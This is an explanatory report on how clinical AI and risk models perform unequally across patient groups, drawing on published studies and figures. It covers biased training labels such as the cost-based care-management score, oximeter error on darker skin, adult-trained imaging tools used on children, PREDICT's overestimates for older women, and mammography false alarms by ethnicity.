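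Some developers try to remove group information from the model. In the marker example, that would return the model to a single cut-off of 5.9 and the minority's sensitivity to 54%. Jones and Glocker prove more generally that, if future patients resemble the training patients, removing group information the model would have used lowers its accuracy. Removal makes sense only if the link between group and illness in the training data is false and will be absent where the hospital uses the model.

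When a vendor can't collect data from more patients in a small group, it can copy the existing patients' records or give them more weight in training. Were and colleagues note that this takes few resources and stops the majority from dominating, but adds no new information. The model may also learn the peculiarities of a few patients because it is trained on their records repeatedly.

### Illness that looks different, or that another illness hides

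In the marker example, being in the minority shifted ill and healthy patients' values equally, so the gap between them stayed the same. Other differences shrink the gap. For example, a second illness can blunt the marker, as severe liver disease can blunt C-reactive protein, an infection marker that the liver makes. In a group with such an illness, patients without the infection might average 4, like uninfected patients in the majority, while those with it average only 6.

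The cut-off of 5.9 again catches 54% of the infected patients in this group, so a hospital that measured only sensitivity would get the same figure as for the ethnic minority. But a separate cut-off raises the minority's sensitivity to 98%, while the best cut-off for patients with the second illness, 5, catches 84% of the infected and falsely flags 16% of the uninfected. Training on more of these patients would not improve on that, because the marker doesn't separate the infected from the uninfected well enough. The model needs another input, such as a test that the second illness doesn't affect.

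A group's illness may also look different in the training data because of how its patients reached the hospital. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group whose doctors diagnose a disease later than in other patients, so its chest X-rays show more advanced disease. A model trained on them learns what late disease looks like in this group and may well miss early cases, where an alert would help most. Jones and Glocker describe a similar problem with ultrasound, where inconsistent referral policies mean that patients in different places are scanned at different stages. Collecting ten times as many images from the same clinics would repeat the fault, but a smaller number of images of early disease might correct it.

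Sometimes biological differences between patient groups cause the unequal errors. Chest disease in children differs from chest disease in adults, and Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, report that models trained only on adult images transfer poorly to children. In this case more training data helps, as long as it comes from children.

According to *No Fair Lunch* (2023), an analysis of bias in medical imaging, it is unclear whether developers have any general remedy, other than collecting better data, when a disease looks different across groups. A disease may also be harder to predict in some groups than in others. A gap in accuracy therefore does not prove that the vendor did something wrong, but a hospital still has to decide whether the model is good enough for the patients it is less accurate for.

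#### Shortcuts

A model may also learn a clue that isn't part of the illness, which is known as **shortcut learning**. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. Many of the images labelled "collapsed lung" come from patients who already have a drain, so a model can score well by detecting the tube. It then fails on patients whose collapsed lung hasn't been treated yet. Shortcuts like this are hard to notice in an internal test, because the held-back images contain the same tubes.

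A model can use group membership itself as a shortcut. Suppose the marker model can tell the two groups apart, but only one in ten minority patients in the training data is ill, instead of half. The cut-off with the fewest errors for that group rises from 4 to about 4.5, and the share of ill minority patients it misses rises from 2% to 7%. The higher cut-off is reasonable if the illness really is that rare in the group, but a mistake if ill minority patients seldom reached the hospital that supplied the data. The training data would look the same in both cases, so *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* leaves the judgment to someone with clinical knowledge of how the difference arose.

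### Labels that stand in badly for the outcome

The best-documented case of a bad label is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the scores from 2013 to 2015 for primary care patients at a large academic hospital, 43,539 of them White and 6,079 Black. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

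The extra care consisted of dedicated nurses, more appointments and closer coordination for people with complex illness. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients who scored above the 55th percentile. It calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and did not use race.

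The vendor wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Claims data have no field for need, so the vendor trained the model to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people cost more on average, and nearly the whole industry made the same choice.

The model predicted costs well and was about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more anemia.

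Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and child care demands that make it harder for poorer patients to get care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage wasn't the cause. A model that predicts costs accurately will necessarily rank these Black patients too low on need.

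To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better product could probably not achieve as large an increase, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year to be predicted, which no model has in advance.

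The researchers also trained three models in the same way on three different labels, which is a fairer guide:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all next-year costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

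Changing the training label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring group and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. The doctors who made the final enrollment decisions raised the Black share much less. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The vendor and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted costs, keeping the patients, inputs and fitting procedure the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A larger sample would not have fixed the problem, because it would only have made the model better at predicting costs.

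#### What later work has added

Later studies have mostly examined how to detect a bad label and what to do when a better one is not available. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer hoped that developers would run basic audits, including "a parity of predictions", before a product reached patients. But the audit has to use the right outcome, because a vendor that compared predicted with actual costs by race would have passed this product. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check, as a reliable and well-measured stand-in for use of care.

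Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, studied the same problem using the artificial version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other on only the 128 that described the patient's current health. At every program size they tested, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

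An additional input normally improves a model's prediction of its label or leaves it unchanged, but it can worsen the prediction of the real outcome. If two patients are equally ill and one spent more last year, past spending correctly indicates that this patient will spend more next year, but indicates little about who will be sicker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that an input does harm when, among patients who are otherwise alike, it is associated with the label in one direction and with the real outcome in the other. A hospital that can't get the vendor to change a label could still ask which inputs reflect use of care rather than illness.

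Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tried to find the fault automatically with AEquity, a measure that estimates how much data a model would need to learn the pattern in each group. Among patients classed as high-risk by total costs, the estimate differed clearly between Black and White patients, which suggests that the label had put different kinds of patient in the same category. Among those classed as high-risk by chronic conditions, the difference disappeared. The test needed only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. Among low-risk patients, some difference remained with every label, so using chronic conditions as the label did not fully solve the problem.

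#### Labels that exist only if somebody acted

Hospital products rarely use cost as a label. A more common fault is a label that depends on what staff did. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines the practice of counting untested patients as disease-free. If clinicians test one group less often than another group at the same risk, more of the first group's ill patients enter the training data as healthy.

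Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Clinicians test 80 of the ill patients in the first group and 50 in the second. The recorded rate is then 8% in the first group and 5% in the second, and a model that can tell the groups apart will learn to predict a lower risk for the second.

The hospital's own test of the model misses the same cases. If the model flags 40 of the 50 recorded cases in the second group, its sensitivity appears to be 80%. If it flags none of the 50 ill patients whom nobody tested, its true sensitivity is 40%. If it flags some of them, those correct alerts will look like false alarms.

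Labels for deterioration have this weakness too. The Epic Deterioration Index's label includes calls to the rapid response team and transfers to intensive care, which both depend on staff decisions. If a frail 90-year-old's doctors and family have decided against intensive care, she won't be transferred there, however ill she becomes. She will count as stable in the data unless someone calls the team, she has an arrest, or she dies in the hospital. Sepsis labels have the same weakness because they often require a clinician to have ordered certain tests or drugs.

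Treatment can even make a dangerous condition look protective. Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra attention saves lives. The records will show a lower death rate among patients with asthma, and a model trained on those records will assign these patients a lower risk. If doctors then used the model's scores to decide who could go home, the scores would favor discharging some of the patients who most needed to stay.

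Image labels often come from software that searches the radiologist's written report. Matsuo and colleagues describe ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled from keywords in the reports, and note that labelling errors can impair models trained on it. These errors can be more common in some patient groups than in others. Gulamali and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the label "no finding" on chest X-rays was wrong about equally often across race and sex, but more often in patients over 80.

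A model's ability to tell groups apart also matters when labels are wrong, but in the opposite direction. Jones and Glocker took eleven combinations of image dataset and patient trait, relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, and compared models trained on the altered labels with models trained on the originals. When the images gave little indication of a patient's group, the altered labels did not significantly harm performance, because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. When the group was easy to recognize, as on chest X-rays, accuracy tended to fall in the mislabelled group because the model had learned a separate rule for those patients from the wrong labels.

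So the ability that helps the minority in the marker example harms it when the labels are biased. A vendor can't tell which case applies from its training data alone, and a hospital can't tell from the model's scores. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to find out how the labels were produced.

### Measurements that err more in some patients

The fourth fault is in the model's inputs, such as readings from pulse oximeters. These finger clips shine red and infrared light through the skin and estimate blood oxygen from how much of each is absorbed, but skin pigment absorbs some of the light too. Zhao and colleagues summarize recent systematic reviews, which found that oximeters may overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin, making staff more likely to miss a dangerous shortage. The problem drew attention in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many patients monitored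 their oxygen at home. Were and colleagues attribute it largely to the data used to develop the devices, which came mostly from White patients. The errors carry over into every model that uses the readings.

In a hypothetical example, two patients on a ward both have a true oxygen saturation of 87%. The oximeter reads 87% for the first, who has light skin, and 91% for the second, who has dark skin. A deterioration model that uses these readings gives the first patient a high score and the second a lower one. Seeing 91%, the nurse has less reason to give the second patient oxygen or call for help.

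The error may then spread from the input to the label. Because nobody called the rapid response team for the second patient, the record may show that she did not deteriorate. The reading and the label are now wrong in the same direction, so the model looks more accurate for patients like her than it is. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* makes a related point, that health records pass on the errors of devices such as oximeters to the AI models trained on them.

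More data would help with some kinds of error but not others. In the marker example, the minority's values might be two units lower because the machine reads two units low for them, not because their blood is different. A separate cut-off would work just as well, since the numbers would be identical. But this works only if the error is about the same size in every patient in the group and the model can identify the group. Health records seldom contain skin tone, and ethnicity is a rough substitute. In American administrative databases, the ethnicity field is also wrong more often for non-White patients, according to Were and colleagues.

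If the size of the error varies from patient to patient, more data can't remove it. That takes a better device or a second measurement. The usual reference is the oxygen level in a sample of arterial blood, and a hospital could compare past samples with oximeter readings taken at about the same time. But staff mostly take these samples from patients who already look unwell, so the comparison would miss many patients whose readings were falsely reassuring.

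### How far more data helps in practice

Gulamali and colleagues tested whether more targeted data collection would close the performance gaps between Black and White patients in chest X-ray models. For each finding, they used AEquity to decide whether to add patients of both races equally or concentrate on one. They then trained models on up to 30,000 images chosen this way. With the first type of model, the gap in AUROC shrank for all nine findings, by 29% to 96.5%.

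Those percentages combine different outcomes. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and rose slightly to 0.70 for White patients. For pneumonia, it stayed at 0.64 for Black patients, and the gap narrowed because results for White patients got worse. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), the AUROC fell by about 0.04 in both groups, even though the gap shrank by 29%. A vendor that reports only a smaller gap may not have improved results for any group, so a buyer should ask for each group's figures before and after.

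With a larger and more accurate model, some gaps hardly changed. For collapsed lung, the AUROC was 0.82 for White patients and 0.74 for Black patients when the researchers collected data in the ordinary way. It was 0.81 and 0.74 both when they balanced the races and when they followed AEquity. The estimates for Black patients are uncertain, but the gap was nearly the same under all three ways of choosing the data. The cause may be how the illness looks or how the labels were produced. Gulamali and colleagues could not check the labels because they had no more reliable set to compare them with.

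Refitting a vendor's model on a hospital's own past records, known as local tuning, has the same limits. It can adjust a cut-off to suit local patients and give more weight to a group that was rare in the vendor's data but is common on the hospital's wards, but it cannot supply labels that the hospital never recorded. If the hospital's clinicians have tested some patients less than others, refitting will build that difference in testing into the model.

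## Age: children and the very old

Children are the patients most likely to be missing from a vendor's training data, because developers build most clinical AI for adults. The data usually include many very old patients, but their records often lack the facts that matter most to their outcomes, such as how frail they are.

### How few children the data contain

Vendors seldom say how many children were in their training data, but many developers use public datasets, and the children in those can be counted. Stanley Hua and colleagues reviewed 203 public imaging datasets in *Nature Health* in April 2026. A third gave no usable ages. In the other 135, only 6,026 of 512,608 patients (1.2%) were children, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, whereas children have about 4% of imaging examinations in the United States. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*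 (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) gives the ratio of adult to child images as 317 to 1 for CT, 298 to 1 for MRI, 128 to 1 for X-rays and 6 to 1 for ultrasound.

Many of the children's images are also of little use to most products. In an earlier version of the count, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025), Erdman, Heller and colleagues found that 70% of the children's X-rays came from one collection of hand images made for estimating bone age. Those images don't help train a model to read chest X-rays. Commercial vendors also buy private images, so the share of children in their training data could be higher.

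### Why adult-trained models misread children

A child's normal anatomy can look like disease or injury in an adult. Growth plates, the strips of cartilage where a child's bones lengthen, appear on X-rays as dark gaps, which a model trained on adult bones may mistake for fractures. An infant's thymus, a gland in the upper chest that shrinks later, can look like a mass. The images also differ because radiographers use less radiation on children, which makes scans noisier, and often shorten MRI scans to avoid sedation. *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology* gives both as reasons why adult-trained models do worse on young children.

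Heart size is the best-studied example. Radiologists compare the heart's width with the chest's, and in adults a ratio above about one half suggests an enlarged heart. Healthy infants often exceed that ratio. Erdman and colleagues trained four models to recognize an enlarged heart, each on a different collection of mostly adult X-rays, and tested them on X-rays of healthy Vietnamese children aged 0 to 10, so every flag was a false alarm. The younger the children, the more of them the models flagged (the correlation with age was −0.93). Adjusting the contrast of the children's images to match the adults' did not help, which suggests the cause was anatomy rather than image quality. This is the same fault as the single cut-off in the marker example.

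Risk scores have a similar problem with vital signs. A heart rate of 140 and 40 breaths a minute are normal in a young infant but would be alarming in an adult at rest. A heart rate of 70 is normal in an adult but dangerously slow in a newborn. A deterioration model with adult cut-offs would therefore raise false alarms about healthy infants and could miss some who are in danger.

### What tests of adult imaging models have found

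In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review in *European Radiology*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that ran an unmodified adult model on patients under 21. They found 20, covering 16 separate groups of 30 to 7,357 children. Half of the studies tested commercial products, and 18 of the 20 reported lower accuracy than in adults. The models performed worst on children aged two and under in every kind of task.

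| Task | Measure | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding lung nodules on CT, conventional software | Sensitivity | 84% | 68% |
| Finding lung nodules on CT, deep learning model | Sensitivity | 96% | 53% |
| Outlining organs on CT | Overlap with an expert's outline (1 is perfect) | 0.80–0.92 | 0.07–0.65 at ages 0–2 |
| Outlining the lungs on X-rays | Overlap with an expert's outline | 0.95 | 0.37 under 2, 0.83 at 2–10, 0.94 at 11–17 |
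| Recognizing pneumonia on X-rays | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.82 at ages 1–5 |
| Judging whether thyroid nodules are malignant | AUROC | 0.92–0.94 | 0.91–0.93 |

Models lost the most accuracy on small targets, such as lung nodules. The deep learning model beat the conventional software in adults but did worse in children, so a children's hospital that relied on adult figures would have chosen the less accurate one for its patients. Size explains part of the drop, since the children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm across and the adults' 11.0 mm. Siemens's Lung CAD, a commercial product, found only 26% of nodules in 30 patients aged 12 to 18 on scans with 3 mm slices, and 39% with 1 mm slices. When the researchers excluded nodules smaller than the software is designed to find, the figures rose to 49% and 68%, compared with 68–100% in other studies of adults.

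The accuracy of Lunit's chest X-ray reader depends heavily on the child's age. The vendor reports an accuracy of 97–99% in adults. On 2,273 X-rays of children in South Korea it was 87.5%, and 81.5% of the wrong results were in children of two or under. When the researchers left out those children and ignored the product's findings on heart size, accuracy rose to 96.9%. A later study found AUROCs of 0.973 to 0.996 for four kinds of finding, but at the standard threshold of 15 the product detected only half of the collapsed lungs in children of two or under. Lowering the threshold to 11 raised that to only 60%.

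A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that age is the cause, because most models lose accuracy at a new hospital. Many of the studies also took their adult figures from other research, and half of the groups of children came from a single center. The comparisons between younger and older children are stronger evidence, since the equipment and staff were mostly the same. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, a commercial adult tool had a specificity of 74% in children aged 2 to 6 and 90% in those aged 7 to 14, with similar sensitivity. Findings were more than twice as common in the younger children, so the tool's positive predictive value was 57% in both groups, and a hospital that tracked only that figure would have missed the difference in specificity.

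*How are adult-trained radiology AI models faring in pediatrics?* (Carey, 2025) describes a review from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in which refitting adult models on children's images significantly improved accuracy in five of the six studies that tried it. None of the refitted models was more accurate in children than the original had been in adults. Hospitals can rarely refit a commercial product themselves, though they may be able to change its threshold.

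#### A brain-bleed detector that held up

Some adult tools work well in older children. In *Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, researchers ran an FDA-cleared adult product on 1,996 head CT scans of patients aged 6 to 17 from 21 sites, and 172 of the scans showed bleeding. Sensitivity was 94.2% and specificity was 94.7%, which the researchers consider comparable to the product's performance in adults. It missed bleeding in about 10 scans and raised false alarms on about 97, giving a positive predictive value of 62.5%. Streaks in the image caused about a fifth of the false alarms, and normal anatomy caused nearly another fifth.

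The true sensitivity may be a little lower, because a scan counted as normal if both the original radiology report and the product missed a bleed. The researchers used software to sort the reports into those with and without a bleed, and three radiologists reviewed only the scans on which the report and the product disagreed. The test also left out children under six, the group in which the other studies suggest problems are most likely.

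#### Models that write a report

Models that produce text can fail children in a less visible way, because fluent wording can hide how uncertain the model is. Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, tried MedGemma, Google's openly available medical model, on X-rays from a hospital system in Africa. One infant had a large collection of fluid around the heart, which made the heart's outline markedly enlarged and globular, but MedGemma reported a normal heart size and clear lungs. In another case it described findings that were not in the image. These cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

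### Products made for children

A pediatric product still needs a local test. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (Kandaswamy, Orenstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on a model for spotting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted the team to meet. The researchers compared 268,102 visits before the alerts began with 331,061 afterwards.

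The model's accuracy in use was substantially below the vendor's figures. Part of the difference may come from the evaluation method, which accounted for the alert threshold and for when the alert appeared, since an alert that comes after the doctor has already recognized sepsis is correct but useless.

With the alerts, children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner and their first antibiotic after 102 minutes instead of 112, though the antibiotic change was only borderline significant. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% of children with sepsis (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis rose from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate would have fallen without the alerts saving any lives.

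Because sepsis is rare among children in emergency departments, even a good model raises many false alarms. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* used records from five US health systems to build models for patients aged 2 months to 17 years, with vital signs adjusted for age. According to PECARN, the emergency-care research network behind the work, the better model had a specificity of 80.7% at a sensitivity of 90%, which meant 59 alerts for each child who developed sepsis.

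A hospital may be able to build a better model for a narrow purpose. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model* describes one that an academic health system built for children who were about to go from the emergency department to intensive care and had not yet received antibiotics. Its AUROC was 0.82, against 0.575 for a vendor's sepsis model. The comparison favors the local model, because its developers fitted it to these children, while the vendor's model had to rank patients who were all seriously ill. Even so, 0.575 is close to chance, and clinicians might well have relied on the vendor's score at the bedside.

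### What the labels say about children

FDA documents often leave it unclear whether a device is meant for children at all. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* describes a review of 876 AI devices the agency had authorized by March 2024. A third were for adults only, half had no mention of children, and 17% (149 devices) had labels that explicitly included them.

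Only 28 of those 149 products had documents showing that their validation data included children. Vendors had validated 22 on adults alone, and the documents for the other 99 gave no information, according to figures that Laborie and colleagues cite. A pediatric label is therefore weak evidence that anyone tested the product on children.

### Using adult tools on children anyway

Refusing every product without good pediatric evidence would leave most children with no AI tool. This matters most where specialists are scarce. Muringathuparambil and colleagues describe health systems in which general clinicians read children's X-rays, or nobody does. Vendors have little reason to fill the gap, because children need fewer scans and their diseases are often rare. The brain-bleed detector also found some bleeds in older children that radiologists had missed, and a ban would lose that benefit.

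But a poor tool is better than none only if it adds to what clinicians would have done without it. If a radiologist still reads every scan as promptly and carefully as before, a missed finding does no extra harm and a false alarm mainly takes up time. If the output delays or replaces that reading, the child may be worse off. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned about adult-trained triage software, which sets the order in which radiologists read scans. Flagged scans move ahead of the rest, so a child whose bleed the software missed would wait behind adults with false alarms. Laborie and colleagues found no published study of triage software in children.

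The danger of using adult-trained AI on children is greater for some diseases than for others. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* cites an adult-trained system that caught as few as 19% of tuberculosis cases in children. At that rate, a clinic that X-rayed children with symptoms and sent home those the software cleared would miss about four in five of the tuberculosis cases among them.

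US physicians may generally use a cleared device outside its labelled purpose, known as off-label use. Whether they should depends on the controls. A hospital should approve a product for a particular age band and finding, since "children" is too broad a category. On the evidence above, it could reasonably consider Lunit's chest reader for children over two with the heart-size finding switched off, and the brain-bleed detector from age six. It would also need to:

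- test the product on its own pediatric images and set a separate threshold if necessary;
- block the product from running on patients outside the approved ages, since software connected to the image archive may otherwise process every scan it receives;
- have a radiologist review every result, and bar the software from sending any child's scan down the queue;
- tell staff which ages the approval covers.

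In *AI implementation in pediatric radiology for patient safety*, written for six radiology societies, Shelmerdine, Naidoo and colleagues also recommend monitoring the software continuously against defined benchmarks, having a procedure for cases where it and the radiologist disagree, and reporting incidents. Small hospitals with few child patients would struggle to do all of this. Laborie and colleagues propose a shared registry of local test results, which would let these hospitals use one another's evidence.

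### The very old

The data include far more old patients than children. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most patients in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, are over 65, although ages 40 to 65 dominate two large American collections. More examples alone may therefore do little for old patients, because their records often leave out what distinguishes one from another.

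Competing causes of death are one reason models can be less accurate for very old patients. Suppose two women of 82 have the same breast tumor, but one is otherwise healthy and the other has heart failure and diabetes. The cancer kills 10% of such patients within five years, and other causes kill 10% of the otherwise healthy women and 40% of those with both conditions. Five-year survival is then about 81% for the healthy woman and 54% for the ill one. A model that uses only age and tumor characteristics predicts the same survival for both. It also misjudges the benefit of treatment, because a drug that halved deaths from the cancer would add 4.5 percentage points to the healthy woman's survival and 3 to the ill woman's. The side effects would probably be harder on the ill woman.

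Frailty is a loss of physical reserve that makes a minor illness dangerous. Two men of 88 can have identical blood results even though one walks to the shops and the other can't get out of bed. A nurse may describe this difference in a note, but a risk score that uses only numerical fields will not take it into account.

Test results are also more often missing when doctors and families have decided against aggressive care. Many models fill in missing results with typical values. If nobody measured the blood lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen) of a very ill 90-year-old, the model may treat it as normal and give a risk score that is too low.

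#### PREDICT and older women with breast cancer

The clearest recent measurement of these effects comes from a study of PREDICT, a statistical tool rather than a commercial AI product. Doctors enter the features of a woman's tumor, her age and her treatment, and PREDICT estimates her chance of survival and the benefit of further treatment. Dutch and international guidelines recommend it. *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* (Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool's predictions with what happened to 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over who had surgery after a diagnosis between 2005 and 2009.

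| Group | Women | Predicted five-year survival | Observed five-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,041 | 81.6% | 74.4% |
| Aged 70–74 | 4,899 | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Aged 80–84 | 2,322 | 74.3% | 64.0% |
| Aged 85 and over | 1,191 | 62.6% | 46.7% |
| No other illness | 1,596 | 83.7% | 82.8% |
| One other illness | 1,730 | 82.1% | 75.4% |
| Three other illnesses | 620 | 80.3% | 66.3% |
| Five or more | 97 | 77.5% | 43.3% |

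PREDICT, which has no input for comorbidity, was nearly accurate for women with no other illness but very inaccurate for those with several. It predicted that 54% of women with five or more other illnesses would be alive at ten years, but only 13% were. Among women without other illnesses, much of the extra error at higher ages disappeared, so comorbidity probably explains most of what looks like an age effect.

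The AUROC was 0.75 at five years, so PREDICT still ranked the women moderately well. But a doctor deciding on chemotherapy for an 85-year-old uses the predicted survival itself, and overestimating it by 16 points makes treatment look more worthwhile than it is.

Missing data weaken the result. The registry had no information on other illnesses for half the women, and none on smoking, which PREDICT uses. When Wolbink and colleagues reran the predictions as if every woman smoked, predicted survival was still 5.1 points too high. They suggest that other tools may be preferable and cite good results for PORTRET, a Dutch model made for older patients. The lead author is funded to put PORTRET into practice, so a hospital should want an independent comparison before switching.

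An earlier version of PREDICT predicted deaths more accurately in older patients. Observed deaths at five years were 7% above the prediction for version 2.0, compared with 39% for version 3.1 in the new study. The two studies covered different women, so the update may not account for the whole difference. The difference is still a reason to retest a model in the oldest patients whenever its developer changes it.

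#### Commercial products

Published tests of commercial products seldom report results separately for patients over 75, and the recent ones that do compare age groups are reassuring but limited. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* evaluates software that detects neck fractures on CT. On 328 scans, 155 with a fracture, the software had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 91.9%. Neither differed significantly between patients aged 18 to 45, 46 to 74, and 75 or over, even though worn joints and bony spurs make older necks harder to read. If the fractures were spread evenly, each group had about 50. A sensitivity of 90% measured on 50 fractures is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so the test could have missed a ten-point difference between age groups.

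*Diagnostic Performance of a Novel AI–Guided Coronary Computed Tomography Algorithm* reports on software that estimates from a heart CT whether the heart muscle is short of blood. In each of two studies, its AUROC was 0.85 in older patients and 0.87 in younger ones. AUROC tends to fall with age even in an unbiased model, so a gap that small is no cause for concern. But because the results are split into only two age groups, performance could be much worse in the over-80s without showing in the figures. Hospitals that want to use such a product on their oldest patients will usually have to measure its accuracy in that group themselves.

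## Ethnicity: what tests of commercial products have found

Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies of radiology products. Of these, 45 described the patients' ethnic make-up, and only eight of those also reported the product's results by ethnic group. Mammography has the best evidence, because screening programmes examine very large numbers of women and learn within a few years which of them had cancer.

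### Mammography products

In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran an FDA-approved product on the mammograms of 4,855 women screened at Duke University between 2016 and 2019, and found a clear gap between ethnic groups. None of the women was diagnosed with cancer in the next two years, so every flag was a false alarm. The researchers chose the women for a broad ethnic mix: 1,351 Asian, 1,316 White, 1,261 Black and 927 Hispanic.

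The product gives a score for its certainty that a mammogram shows cancer. At the vendor's threshold, the odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women (uncertainty range 1.2 to 1.8) and 0.7 times as high for Asian women (0.5 to 0.9). If the product falsely flagged 10% of White women, it would falsely flag about 14% of Black women and 7% of Asian women. The researchers did not highlight a difference for Hispanic women, the smallest group. The difference by age was larger, with odds 1.9 times as high at ages 71 to 80 as at 51 to 60. A separate score, for the risk of cancer in the following year, also raised more false alarms in Black women and in women with extremely dense breasts.

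The analysis took account of ethnicity, age and breast density together, so age differences between the groups don't explain the result. Other illness might explain part of it. RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) shows one of the false alarms, in a 59-year-old Black woman. The product had marked calcium in her breast arteries as suspicious and given the mammogram a score of 96. Calcified breast arteries are more common in people with diabetes or kidney disease, which the analysis did not account for.

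The test can't show whether the product misses more cancers in any group, because none of the women had cancer. A product that generally gives Black women higher scores might also catch more of their cancers. Walston and colleagues report that the device maker sponsored the study, but this doesn't seem to have softened the result.

Other work also suggests that features of the breast account for some apparent racial gaps. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested a research model rather than a product. Race no longer predicted false alarms once the researchers adjusted for what the images showed, but breast density still did. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, examined 24,427 mammograms from Johns Hopkins, where radiologists use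 Transpara. Among women without cancer, Transpara put 2.7% of those with no previous breast surgery or biopsy clip (a small marker left in the breast) in its highest risk category, compared with 5.9% of those who had had surgery and 6.2% of those with a clip. Among the women with surgery or clips, those it falsely flagged were less often White.

Surgical history can also hide a racial gap in false alarm rates. At Johns Hopkins, White women made up 70% of the women who had had breast surgery and 65% of those with neither surgery nor a clip. Because surgery makes false alarms more likely, this difference would raise the overall false alarm rate for White women and make it look closer to the rate for other women.

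#### Tests that found no gap

The largest American test is *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026). It compares 370,692 mammograms taken before five radiology practices in four states began using DeepHealth's product with 208,891 taken afterwards. The product assisted the radiologist who read the mammogram. If it rated a case as suspicious and the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast specialist reviewed the case, which happened in 8% of cases.

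Cancer detection rose by about a fifth in every ethnic group, ranging from a 20.4% increase in Black women to 22.5% in women of "other race". The recall figures varied more between groups. The last column of the table shows the number of additional recalls per additional cancer detected.

| Group | Mammograms read with AI | Additional cancers found per 1,000 | Additional recalls per 1,000 | Additional recalls per additional cancer |
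|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70,320 | 1.23 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Black | 53,741 | 0.91 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Hispanic | 44,753 | 0.73 | 9.9 | 14 |
| Other | 40,077 | 0.96 | 3.1 | 3 |

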